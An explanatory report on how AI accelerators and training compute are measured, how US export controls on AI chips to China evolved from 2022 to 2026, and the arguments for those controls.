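# The US lead over China in AI chips and notable AI models, and the effect of chip export controls

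## AI accelerators, computing power and how both are measured

An AI accelerator is a processor that does the arithmetic behind AI models. Developing a leading model takes tens of thousands of them working together, and answering the public's queries takes more. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted which accelerators and chipmaking machines companies may sell to China. Supporters and critics of that policy disagree about how much computing power each country has, how much of the difference comes from the restrictions, and whether the difference affects the quality of the models. Most of the figures they argue over measure either how fast chips can calculate or how many calculations went into training a model, and both are called "compute".

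### Training a model and running it

A language model consists of numbers called parameters, often hundreds of billions of them. It handles text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To process a token, the hardware multiplies parameters by numbers that represent the text and adds up the results. Nearly all of this work is multiplication of large matrices, or grids of numbers. Graphics processing units (GPUs), which Nvidia and other companies first designed to draw images for games, suit the task better than ordinary processors because they carry out thousands of simple operations at once. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) traces how Nvidia then specialized them. In 2017 Nvidia added tensor cores, which are circuits devoted to matrix arithmetic. In one cycle of the chip's clock, a first-version tensor core could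 multiply two four-by-four matrices and add a third, which takes 64 multiply-and-add steps.

Training sets the parameters. Software feeds text through the model, compares the model's prediction of each next token with the real one, works backward through the calculation to find how each parameter contributed to the error, and adjusts all of them slightly. It repeats this over trillions of tokens. The chips work together on this one job for weeks or months and must exchange results throughout.

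Inference, or running a finished model, has two stages. During prefill, the accelerator processes the user's whole prompt at once, so each parameter it fetches from memory is used for many tokens. During decode, it produces the answer one token at a time. For each new token, it has to read the parameters again, along with the key-value cache, which stores intermediate results from the conversation so far. According to the Institute for Progress' *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), training and prefill are usually limited by arithmetic speed, and decode by memory speed. But training also needs fast memory, as McGuire points out in *China’s AI Chip Deficit*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations.

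### The parts of an accelerator and who makes them

A "chip" is usually a package of several pieces of silicon, called dies. Nvidia's H100, which began shipping in 2022 and has become the standard for comparing accelerators, contains one logic die and five stacks of memory.

The logic die contains the arithmetic units. A foundry manufactures chips that other companies design. It prints the circuits onto a silicon wafer layer by layer using lithography, in which a machine projects light through a patterned mask. The finer the pattern, the more transistors fit on each square millimeter. Machines that use extreme ultraviolet light print the finest patterns, and only the Dutch company ASML sells them. Older machines use deep ultraviolet light and can approach the same density only by exposing a layer several times, which is slower and costs more. TSMC in Taiwan makes the logic dies for Nvidia,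 AMD, Google and Amazon. SMIC is the leading foundry in China.

Lithography also limits dies to about 850 square millimeters, according to Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI hardware and models. Large dies are wasteful even well below that limit, because a larger die is more likely to contain a defect. Epoch AI calculates that a process that yields 70% working dies at 137 square millimeters would yield only about 12% at 800.

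High-bandwidth memory (HBM) sits beside the logic die and feeds it data. Manufacturers stack ordinary memory dies to fit more capacity into the same area, then connect the stack to the logic die through thousands of very fine wires. Nvidia buys HBM from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. CXMT, China's largest memory manufacturer, has only begun to produce HBM in volume. Memory and lithography are the two weakest points of the Chinese chip industry.

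Packaging joins the logic and the memory on an interposer, a slab of silicon that holds only dense wiring. TSMC's version of the process is called CoWoS, for chip-on-wafer-on-substrate. It lets designers get around the limit on die size by placing several dies side by side. Nvidia's Blackwell generation, the successor to the H100's Hopper generation, combines two large logic dies with eight stacks of HBM. This makes assembly more delicate, and one failure can ruin a package full of good parts. Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* tracks logic wafers, CoWoS packaging and HBM separately, because two accelerators may use them in quite different proportions and a count of finished chips does not show which of the three is scarce.

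Outside the package, links carry data between accelerators. Nvidia's NVLink connects 72 Blackwell chips in a rack, and each chip can send 900 gigabytes per second to the others. Data that leaves the rack travels over a slower network, at about 100 gigabytes per second per chip.

The companies whose brands appear on accelerators mostly design them and leave the manufacturing to others. Nvidia and AMD design GPUs for sale to other firms. Google and Amazon design accelerators chiefly for their own data centers, and *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) describes the outside help they use. Google designs the overall architecture of its tensor processing unit (TPU), and the American chip company Broadcom turns this into a physical design and orders the chips from TSMC. Amazon bought a chip designer, Annapurna Labs, to develop its Trainium and Inferentia chips, and also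 uses the design firms Marvell and Alchip. Huawei designs the Ascend series, the best-known Chinese accelerators.

### Measuring a chip's speed

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, and accelerators perform hundreds or thousands of trillions of them per second (TFLOP/s). The speed depends on how many bits the chip uses to store each number. Common formats use 16, 8 or 4 bits. Halving the bits typically doubles the speed but increases rounding error, so a speed is hard to interpret without knowing the format.

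Total processing performance (TPP), the measure on which US export limits rest, folds speed and format into one number. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) contains the legal definition. The bureau, part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces export controls. Its formula is:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

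MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak number of multiply-and-add steps per second, in trillions. The formula multiplies it by 2 because the industry counts each step as two operations, so 2 × MacTOPS is normally the speed printed on the datasheet. If a chip supports several number formats, its TPP is the highest value among them.

One trap lies in the datasheets themselves. Nvidia lists the H100 at 3,958 TFLOP/s for 8-bit numbers, but an asterisk marks that figure as a speed with sparsity. Sparsity is a shortcut that works only when at least two of every four numbers in a matrix are zero and the chip can skip them. The legal definition uses dense matrices, without the shortcut, which halves the figure to 1,979. For the H20, a cut-down H100 that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market, Tom's Hardware's *New Nvidia AI GPUs designed to get around US export bans* gives 296 TFLOP/s at 8 bits.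 The calculation is then short:

- H100: 1,979 × 8 = 15,832 TPP
- H20: 296 × 8 = 2,368 TPP

The 16-bit format gives the same answer for the H20, since its speed there is 148 TFLOP/s and 148 × 16 is again 2,368.

Analysts add up different chips by converting them to H100-equivalents (H100e). You et al. define this unit by peak dense 8-bit speed, so an H20, at 296 TFLOP/s against the H100's 1,979, counts as about 0.15 H100e. Amazon's Trainium2 counts as about two-thirds of an H100e, so a data center with 300,000 of them has roughly 200,000 H100e. Huawei's Ascend 910C has no native 8-bit floating-point format, so Epoch AI compares its 16-bit speed with the H100's, which is 989 TFLOP/s.

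TPP and H100e give consistent comparisons within one generation of chips, but they can differ across generations because newer chips add shorter number formats. The Institute for Progress puts Nvidia's GB300, a Blackwell chip, at 5,000 TFLOP/s with 8-bit numbers and 15,000 with 4-bit numbers, a format the H100 lacks. By 8-bit speed, the GB300 is equivalent to 2.5 H100s, but its TPP of 60,000 is 3.8 times the H100's. Comparing the GB300's 4-bit speed with the H100's 8-bit speed gives a ratio of 7.6. In December 2025 the institute preferred the 8-bit comparison, reasoning that no leading developer was yet known to be training large models in a way that used the extra 4-bit speed. That judgment will become outdated as practice changes, and a ratio between two generations of chips is hard to interpret unless its author names the number format.

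### What peak speed leaves out

TPP and H100e both measure the arithmetic a chip could do if data always arrived on time, which can differ greatly from how useful the chip is. The H20, for example, has the same link speed as the H100 and better memory, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s China-Compliant H20 GPU Has 41% Fewer Cores*. SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA H200 SXM* lists the H200, a later version of the H100, with the same peak speed and much more memory.

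| | H100 | H20 | H200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense 8-bit speed (TFLOP/s) | 1,979 | 296 | 1,979 |
| TPP | 15,832 | 2,368 | 15,832 |
| H100e | 1 | 0.15 | 1 |
| Memory (gigabytes) | 80 | 96 | 141 |
| Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) | 3.35 | 4.0 | 4.8 |
| NVLink speed (gigabytes per second) | 900 | 900 | 900 |

Memory bandwidth is the rate at which data moves between a chip's memory and its logic. A model with 70 billion parameters at 8 bits each takes up 70 gigabytes, all of which the chip must read to write one token for one user. An H100 can do that at most 48 times a second and an H20 57 times, so the H20 is about a fifth faster at this task despite having 15% of the H100's arithmetic speed. Before the H20 entered mass production, Patel, Nishball and Xie (2023) reported in *Nvidia's New China AI Chips Circumvent US Restrictions* that it outperformed the H100 by just over 20% in running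 language models.

The H20's advantage depends on how many users the chip serves at once. When it answers many users together, it reads the parameters from memory once for all of them, so with enough users its speed is limited by arithmetic rather than memory bandwidth. Going by the published specifications and ignoring the key-value cache, the H20 reaches that point at fewer than 40 simultaneous users and the H100 at about 300. Once the H20 is limited by arithmetic, the H100 pulls ahead. The H20 is therefore strong for some kinds of inference but weak for training, and the figure of 0.15 H100e reflects only its training performance.

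Memory capacity also affects performance. In SemiAnalysis' *Qwen 3.8 Flash Next 176B-A6B · Chip comparison*, the H200 produced 171% more tokens per second than the H100 on one model and setting, although the two chips have the same peak speeds and the H200 has only 43% more memory bandwidth. A likely reason is that the model's parameters fill most of the H100's memory, which leaves little room for the key-value cache and limits how many users the chip can serve at a time. The Institute for Progress gives this explanation for a similar result with an older model. A rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) now uses memory bandwidth alongside TPP.

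Links between chips matter most when a job is spread over many of them. A chip sits idle while it waits for results from another, and the wait grows as the cluster gets larger or the network gets slower. A total in H100e does not reflect the links, so ten thousand accelerators have the same total whether they are joined by fast links or are unconnected in separate buildings.

Utilization is the share of a chip's peak speed that a job achieves. It varies with the software and between chipmakers. Epoch AI cites a measurement in which the same rack of Nvidia chips produced 1,920 tokens per second per chip with one model-serving program and 9,228 with another. McGuire notes that the Ascend 910C has about 80% of the H100's TPP, yet researchers at DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, found that it performed only 60% as well.

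### Counting the compute in a trained model

A model's training compute is a total, in FLOP, and not a speed. For a language model the standard estimate is:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

The 6 is the approximate number of FLOP that training takes per parameter for each token. Running a token forward through the model takes one multiplication and one addition for each parameter, or 2 FLOP. Working backward takes about twice as many, 4 FLOP, because the software has to calculate how the error depends on both the parameters and the intermediate results at each layer. The estimate omits some smaller terms, such as the work of relating each token to earlier ones, which grows with the length of the text.

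The distinction between active and total parameters matters because many recent models are mixtures of experts, which divide their parameters into groups and send each token through only a few. The Qwen model in the SemiAnalysis comparison has 176 billion parameters but uses about 6 billion for each token. The formula uses the active 6 billion, since using the total would overstate the compute almost thirtyfold.

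For example, training a model with 100 billion active parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³ = 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Ten thousand H100s working with 16-bit numbers could do this in seven days at peak speed, or in two to three weeks at 40% utilization.

The formula covers only the main training run on text, not failed runs, experiments, or later training in which the model generates many answers and software rewards the good ones. If a developer publishes neither the number of parameters nor the number of training tokens, analysts can estimate the total by multiplying the number of chips, their peak speed, the length of the run and an assumed utilization.

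## The US chip export rules from 2022 to 2026

US export law restricts chip sales mainly by requiring sellers to get a license from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), and seldom by banning sales outright. BIS publishes how it will treat applications. Under a "presumption of denial", an applicant should expect a refusal. Under "case-by-case review", officials decide each application on its facts. BIS can therefore change policy toward China by changing which chips need a license or how it reviews applications. From 2022 to 2024 it mostly required licenses for more chips, and in January 2026 it made licenses easier to get.

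Most of these chips are made in Taiwan, where American law does not ordinarily apply. BIS regulates them through the foreign direct product rule, which extends US jurisdiction to certain goods that foreign companies make with American technology, software or equipment. Advanced foundries all use American machines, so a controlled accelerator from TSMC is subject to US licensing wherever it is sold.

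### October 2022: arithmetic speed and links

In late August 2022 the US government told Nvidia by letter that it needed a license to sell China the A100, its main data center chip at the time, or the H100, which was about to succeed it. On October 7 BIS followed with a general rule. An accelerator needed a license for China if it met two conditions together:

- its TPP, as BIS later named the measure, was 4,800 or more;
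- it could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more.

BIS evidently set both thresholds to cover the A100 and all better chips. The A100 performs 312 TFLOP/s with 16-bit numbers, and 312 × 16 = 4,992. Its NVLink connections run at 600 gigabytes per second.

The rule applied only to chips that met both conditions, so Nvidia could keep selling to China by slowing the links between chips. The A800, announced in November 2022, had the A100's full arithmetic speed but links of 400 gigabytes per second. The H800 likewise kept the H100's arithmetic speed but had slower links, so Chinese customers could legally buy a chip with a TPP of 15,832, more than three times the limit. The slower links didn't affect jobs that fitted on one chip. They did slow large training runs, but engineers could recover part of the lost speed by arranging the work so that less data had to move.

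The rule also required licenses for chipmaking equipment going to Chinese factories that made advanced memory chips or logic chips at the 16/14-nanometer generation or finer, and it barred Americans from helping such factories without permission. China filed a complaint at the World Trade Organization in December 2022. The following summer, it began to require export licenses for gallium and germanium, two metals used in electronics. China is by far the largest producer of both.

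### October 2023: the link test goes

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) closed the gap by amending the 2022 rule. It replaced link speed with performance density as a criterion for which accelerators needed a license. Performance density is a chip's TPP divided by the area of its logic dies in square millimeters. Without this test, a seller could offer small, dense chips that each stayed under the TPP limit, and the customer could combine many of them.

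The new rule has two tiers. A data center chip falls into the upper tier, with a presumption of denial for China, if it has

- a TPP of at least 4,800, or
- a TPP of at least 1,600 and a performance density of at least 5.92.

It falls into the lower tier, where a seller may be able to proceed after notifying BIS, if it has

- a TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800 and a density from 1.6 up to 5.92, or
- a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density from 3.2 up to 5.92.

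Both the A800 and the H800 fell in the upper tier. Nvidia responded with the H20, which has a TPP of 2,368, about 1% below the 2,400 threshold for the first lower-tier category. It also needed a density under 3.2 to stay out of the second. Nvidia used the H100's 814-square-millimeter logic die with many of the arithmetic units disabled, which gave a density of about 2.9 (2,368 ÷ 814). A smaller die with the same number of working units would have been cheaper to make but would have exceeded the density limit.

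| | A100 | A800 | H100 | H800 | H20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPP | 4,992 | 4,992 | 15,832 | 15,832 | 2,368 |
| Link speed (gigabytes per second) | 600 | 400 | 900 | 400 | 900 |
| Performance density | 6.0 | 6.0 | 19.4 | 19.4 | 2.9 |
| License for China under the 2022 test | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| License for China under the 2023 test | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

The 2023 test did not limit memory or the links between chips, so Nvidia could cut the H20's arithmetic speed and still keep it strong at inference. BIS's previous rule had weakened Chinese training clusters slightly, and the new one weakened them a great deal while leaving much of inference alone. Restricting training more than inference seemed sensible in 2023, but less so once developers began to train models by having them generate huge numbers of answers, which is inference work.

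The 2023 rule also extended the license requirement to any firm headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, a group that includes China and that BIS calls Country Group D:5. A Chinese company could no longer avoid the rule by ordering through a subsidiary in Singapore. In the same package, BIS added two Chinese chip developers and their subsidiaries, 13 entities in total, to the Entity List, its register of foreign parties that need a license to receive US goods. Foundries need a license to send chips to these companies, according to *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg.

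### December 2024: high-bandwidth memory

Chinese designers could still buy high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which Chinese factories could not supply in volume. The Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) added HBM to the list of controlled items. It covers stacks with a memory bandwidth density (bandwidth divided by area) of more than 2 gigabytes per second per square millimeter. Each of the H100's five stacks supplies about 670 gigabytes per second and covers little more than 100 square millimeters, which gives a density of around 6. BIS stated that all HBM then in production exceeded the limit. A new foreign direct product rule extended the license requirement to the South Korean manufacturers.

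The HBM limit applies to memory sold separately. Once a manufacturer packages HBM stacks with a logic die, the product counts as an accelerator, and the TPP and density tests determine whether it needs a license. Huawei could no longer buy stacks for its Ascend chips without a license, but a Chinese data center could still buy H20s, each with 96 gigabytes of HBM.

BIS issued the rule together with new controls on chipmaking equipment and 140 additions to the Entity List. China responded within a day by banning exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, and a week later it opened an antitrust investigation of Nvidia.

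### The AI Diffusion Rule

In its last days, the Biden administration extended its chip controls to most of the world. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), published on January 15, 2025, required a license for advanced accelerators almost everywhere, partly because chips sold freely to third countries could then reach China. It also introduced the first controls on model weights, the parameters of a trained model. These applied to the most advanced models whose developers had not published the weights.

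The plan sorted countries into three groups. The United States and 18 allies could trade with few restrictions, while China and other embargoed countries remained barred. BIS capped the number of chips for the large group in between, Export Compliance Daily reported. Each country's basic allowance was 790 million TPP through 2027, or about 50,000 H100s at 15,832 TPP each, enough for one large training cluster by the standards of the time. Orders of up to 26.9 million TPP per buyer each year, or roughly 1,700 H100s, did not count toward the cap. Exporters had until May 15 to comply with most of the plan, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*.

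Chip companies objected to the rule, as did partner governments placed in the middle group. Two days before the compliance date, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it. The rule stayed in the regulations, unenforced, until the replacement came eighteen months later.

Few people noticed that BIS's decision not to enforce the Diffusion Rule also made it unclear whether the 2023 requirement for Chinese companies abroad still applied. The Diffusion Rule had rewritten that provision. BIS said in guidance issued on May 31, 2026, that the requirement did still apply, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau* (2026). NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* reports that the administration had left a loophole open in the intervening year, and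 that nobody knew how many chips had been shipped through it. The guidance did not require data centers to stop using the chips they already had.

A less conspicuous rule from the same week in January 2025 remained in force. It addresses the risk that a foundry will make a controlled accelerator for a Chinese designer who has disguised the chip's purpose. The foundry now has to presume that any advanced logic chip it makes is a data center accelerator that needs a license, unless it can overcome that presumption. According to a later summary by the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026), it could do so if BIS had approved the designer, if an approved packaging company handled the chip, or if the designer met the criteria for an "authorized" designer.

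### The H20 stopped and restarted

The next change came on April 9, 2025, when the government told Nvidia by letter that it needed a license to sell China the H20 or any other chip that matched its memory bandwidth, its link bandwidth or a combination of the two. The published thresholds do not include this requirement. It was the first time the United States had restricted an accelerator for the qualities that make it good at inference. Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion because it had stock and purchase commitments that it could not use elsewhere.

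The halt lasted three months. In mid-July Nvidia announced that the government had promised to grant licenses, and administration officials linked the reversal to trade talks in which China had agreed to ease its restrictions on rare earths. In August Nvidia and its competitor AMD agreed to give the US government 15% of their revenue from the H20 and AMD's comparable MI308 in China. The arrangement had no clear legal basis. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 forbids BIS from charging a fee for license applications. In late August Nvidia told investors that the government had not yet issued a regulation to put the payment into effect.

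By then the Chinese government was discouraging purchases of Nvidia's chips. On July 31 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the H20, including that someone could track or disable it remotely. Nvidia denied that its chips had any such backdoor. During August Chinese officials urged companies to avoid the H20, especially for government work. In September the regulator told large technology companies to stop ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, another chip that Nvidia had made for the Chinese market. Nvidia's H20 sales were about $50 million in the quarter that ended in October 2025, so the US government's 15% share would have been less than $8 million.

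### January 2026: H200s case by case

On December 8, 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China and AMD could sell the MI325X there, in return for a 25% payment to the US government, according to the law firm Pillsbury. The H200 has 6.7 times the total processing performance (TPP) of the H20, and Nvidia had not weakened it for export.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the decision into law on January 15, 2026. The H200 still needs a license, but BIS replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. AMD's MI325X, at about 20,900 TPP and 6,000 gigabytes per second, is just within both limits. Nvidia's Blackwell chips are far outside them. The GB300, for example, has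 a TPP of 60,000.

An applicant has to certify, with supporting data, that it meets a long list of conditions:

- The chip was already on commercial sale in the United States, and exports will not delay any American order or divert foundry capacity from American customers.
- Total exports of the product to China and Macau will be at most half of what the seller has shipped to customers for use in the United States, measured in TPP.
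- The chips are not for military, intelligence or weapons use, and no military or blacklisted party will get remote access to them.
- The buyer screens its own customers, and the seller gives BIS a list of intended remote users with headquarters in China and seven other places.
- If the buyer rents out the chips, its customers will not transfer model weights trained on them to anyone whom the license application did not disclose, unless BIS agrees.
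- An independent American laboratory tests every shipment in the United States before export. It may test a sample from the batch.

The volume limit is looser than it appears because it counts all American shipments since the product first went on sale. Past purchases therefore count toward China's allowance even after American buyers have moved on to Blackwell. The testing condition lets the government collect its share as an import duty, which avoids the problem of taxing an export. Chips made in Taiwan have to pass through American customs to be tested, and on January 14 Trump had imposed a 25% tariff on imports of this class of chip, with exemptions for those that stay in the country for uses such as American data centers.

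BIS kept the presumption of denial for chips shipped to China from a third country and for chips going to Chinese companies' data centers outside China, apparently because the US government could inspect and tax only shipments that left from the United States. A company such as Alibaba was therefore more likely to get H200s for a data center in Shanghai than for one in Kuala Lumpur.

### What became of the H200 licenses

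BIS approved the export of more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to China from December 2025 through May 2026, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). The figure comes from licensing records that the House Foreign Affairs Committee released on November 19, 2026. Each entry is labeled "Approved, not shipped", so the total is the most those licenses allowed and isn't evidence that any chips were delivered.

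How BIS made these decisions has become a political issue. Citing three people with knowledge of the matter, The Information reported in November 2026 that Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees BIS, had pressed staff to speed up H200 approvals (*U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*). According to Stanciuc's (2026) account of that report, *Nvidia H200 sales to China were fast-tracked by a top US official*, Kessler sometimes did so over the objections of other agencies. Those objections matter because the departments of State, Defense and Energy normally review license applications alongside Commerce.

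Times of AI's *NYT* (2026), a summary of a *New York Times* investigation, describes a license that allowed New Matrix, a Beijing company, to assemble H200 servers. The reporters found its office empty and traced ties to Wise Road, a company on a US blacklist. The January rule requires sellers and buyers to certify who will use the chips, and such certifications would be hard to rely on with a buyer like this.

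American approval led to few sales because the Chinese government had decided to restrict imports of the chips. In mid-January 2026, Reuters reported that Chinese customs officials had told import agents that H200s could not enter the country. Later that month, it reported that Beijing had let a few large companies import a first batch. Beijing seems to have been rationing the chips, letting the leading developers have some of those they could not replace and pushing everyone else toward Huawei and other domestic suppliers. ABC News' *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall* (2026) reported in June that the Chinese government was already encouraging the use of domestic chips by the time the United States agreed to the sales. Analysts at Bernstein expected Nvidia's share of the Chinese market to shrink to about 8% for the year.

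An industry analyst quoted in the same ABC News article said Chinese buyers still wanted more AI chips than they could get, and the article cites several smuggling cases. Chinese companies were also renting restricted chips in other countries, which neither government had banned.

### November 2026: remote access

Renting chips abroad was legal because BIS did not count providing computing power over a network as an export. It gave this advice in 2009 and confirmed it in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese developer could therefore train a model in Malaysia on Nvidia's best chips, which it could not import, and download the model.

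The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) has restricted such access since November 19. It is an interim final rule, which means it took effect before the public comment period, which ends on January 19, 2027. The rule uses the term "Super Intelligence", or SI, throughout because an executive order has substituted it for "artificial intelligence".

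The rule's license requirement applies to the hardware, although news reports often describe the rule as treating remote access as an export. Wiley considers that BIS has narrowed its old position without abandoning it. Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced chips to any country needs a license if they know that a data center will use the chips to give "significant" computing power to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another D:5 country. In export law, "knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability, so a seller cannot avoid the requirement by not asking how the chips will be used. BIS will review applications case by case.

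"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). In H100s:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758

The limit is the same for the H200. For GB300s, which have 60,000 TPP each, it is 200 chips, or fewer than three racks. Much of the GB300's TPP comes from its 4-bit format, and in 8-bit computation 200 GB300s are only as fast as 500 H100s. The rule is therefore stricter for data centers with the newest hardware than for those with Hopper chips.

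At 40% utilization, the training run of 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP in the previous section's example would take a cluster of 758 H100s almost eight months, compared with two to three weeks for ten thousand H100s. A Chinese company can still rent enough chips abroad without a license to serve a modest product or run experiments, but not enough to train a leading model.

The rule has several provisions against evasion. Morrison Foerster notes that the threshold applies to a single data center or to a group of sites networked to share resources and work as a unit. An operator therefore cannot avoid it by dividing a large cluster among neighboring buildings. The rule also covers changes of use. If a data center bought its chips for Australian customers and later rents them to a Chinese customer, it needs a license at that point, even if it had no part in the original export. The rule also applies to chips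 in foreign-made servers, however small the American share of the server's value. It exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products for shoppers or videos for social media users.

Data centers that already served Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license to continue. Without one, they face "future export restrictions", which presumably means trouble buying more chips. The law firm Morrison Foerster expects disputes over this, since BIS also makes assertions about the legality of earlier arrangements that the firm calls contestable.

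The rule does three more things.

The rule requires licenses to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher than normal risk that buyers will divert them. The Commerce Secretary can add countries. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if their suppliers file reports, which *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) says are monthly. An American cloud company can therefore keep building in Malaysia while a local competitor waits for a license. BIS also threatens penalties, including import restrictions, against governments that tolerate evasion.

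It tightens the foundry rule of January 2025. Foundries and packaging companies must presume that an advanced chip is a controlled accelerator, and they now have fewer ways to overcome that presumption if the chip's designer, or the designer's ultimate parent, is in a country where exports of such chips require a license. The concern is that a Chinese company might use a design firm in another country to have TSMC make its accelerators.

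It formally repeals most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including the controls on model weights. BIS kept a license exception from that rule for companies in the chip supply chain, and also kept the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips. Without that reach, controls on accelerators made in Taiwan and assembled in Malaysia would have large gaps.

### Who is making the policy now

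The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule and ordered the bureau to issue it. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan that they had never seen this happen before.

US officials suspect Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rented computing power to Chinese customers, of diverting Nvidia chips to China. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had accused the Commerce Department of acting too late against the company. Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick might have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China. In reply, the Commerce and Justice departments published a chronology that dates the investigation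 to 2024.

The November rule leaves the January policy on H200s in place, so it isn't a general turn toward stricter controls. After Congress released the licensing records, Bessent said that chip exports to China needed no further restrictions, according to the Associated Press' *Treasury Secretary Says No Further Restrictions are Needed for Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026). For now, the administration is willing to let China buy good chips that pass through American customs, but not rent better ones elsewhere.

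Many in Congress want to go further. The House has passed Representative Michael Lawler's Remote Access Security Act, which would bring remote access under the export control statute. BIS could then regulate the rental service directly rather than through the hardware, and a later administration could not remove that authority by rewriting a regulation. Tang describes Senate proposals that would let Congress review licenses for sales of advanced AI chips to China, have Commerce track chips after sale, and press the Netherlands and Japan to match American limits on chipmaking equipment. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) lists Lawler's bill and the MATCH Act, which concerns the allies, as the ones to watch. None of these had become law by early December 2026.

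Companies are already acting ahead of the February deadline. Nvidia has reportedly told its partners to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries, and banks have put related loans on hold. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a summary of that research firm's findings, $12.58 billion in AI cloud business has been delayed or canceled since the rule appeared. SemiAnalysis expects Chinese developers to move training back to China and keep inference abroad. That would fit the threshold, since a company can spread inference over many small, unconnected sites but needs linked chips to train a large model.

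## The case that export controls protect the US lead

Supporters of the chip controls mostly want them tighter. At a Senate Banking Committee hearing on December 3, 2026, the Republican chairman, Tim Scott, said of advanced chips going to China that "that door must be slammed shut" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, accused Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, of putting national security at risk for profit (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). In January 2025, Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, and Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, argued for strong controls in The Wall Street Journal (*Trump Can Keep America's AI Advantage*, 2025).

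The most detailed versions of the argument come from McGuire at the Council on Foreign Relations, from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, and from Anthropic. Put together, it runs as follows:

1. More compute produces more capable models.
2. The United States and its allies control the chips, memory and machines that compute depends on.
3. China cannot replace them for years.
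4. Accelerators are scarce, so a chip sold to China is one that an American or allied user does not get.
5. Withholding chips and chipmaking machines therefore preserves the US lead in AI, and may widen it.

### Why chips

In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Amodei uses round numbers to illustrate how capability rises with compute. If a $1 million training run produces a model that solves 20% of important coding tasks, a $10 million run might reach 40% and a $100 million run 60%. A training method that doubles efficiency would cut the cost of the 40% model to $5 million and the 60% model to $50 million. Amodei says developers respond to such gains by training a better model for the same money or more, so demand for chips does not fall. American companies can also adopt an efficient Chinese method and run it on more hardware.

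McGuire estimates that the compute used for a leading training run has grown by a factor of 4.2 a year since 2018. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) adds that researchers also need compute for the experiments that lead to better methods, and that AI models increasingly do some of this research. On this view, a country with more chips can train larger models and also find better methods sooner.

Supporters concentrate on chips because they see few other American advantages. McGuire considers China equal or superior to the United States in data, research talent, algorithms, applications and electricity. Tarun Chhabra, who coordinated technology policy on Biden's National Security Council before joining Anthropic, told a Senate subcommittee that China had added more than ten times as much generating capacity as the United States in 2024. In the same testimony, *Countering China's Challenge to American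 AI Leadership* (2025), he called chips and the tools for making them "the single most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap. The US government can refuse to license their export, but it can do little about the number of Chinese engineers. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), Amodei has asked for tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment rather than a ban on open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download.

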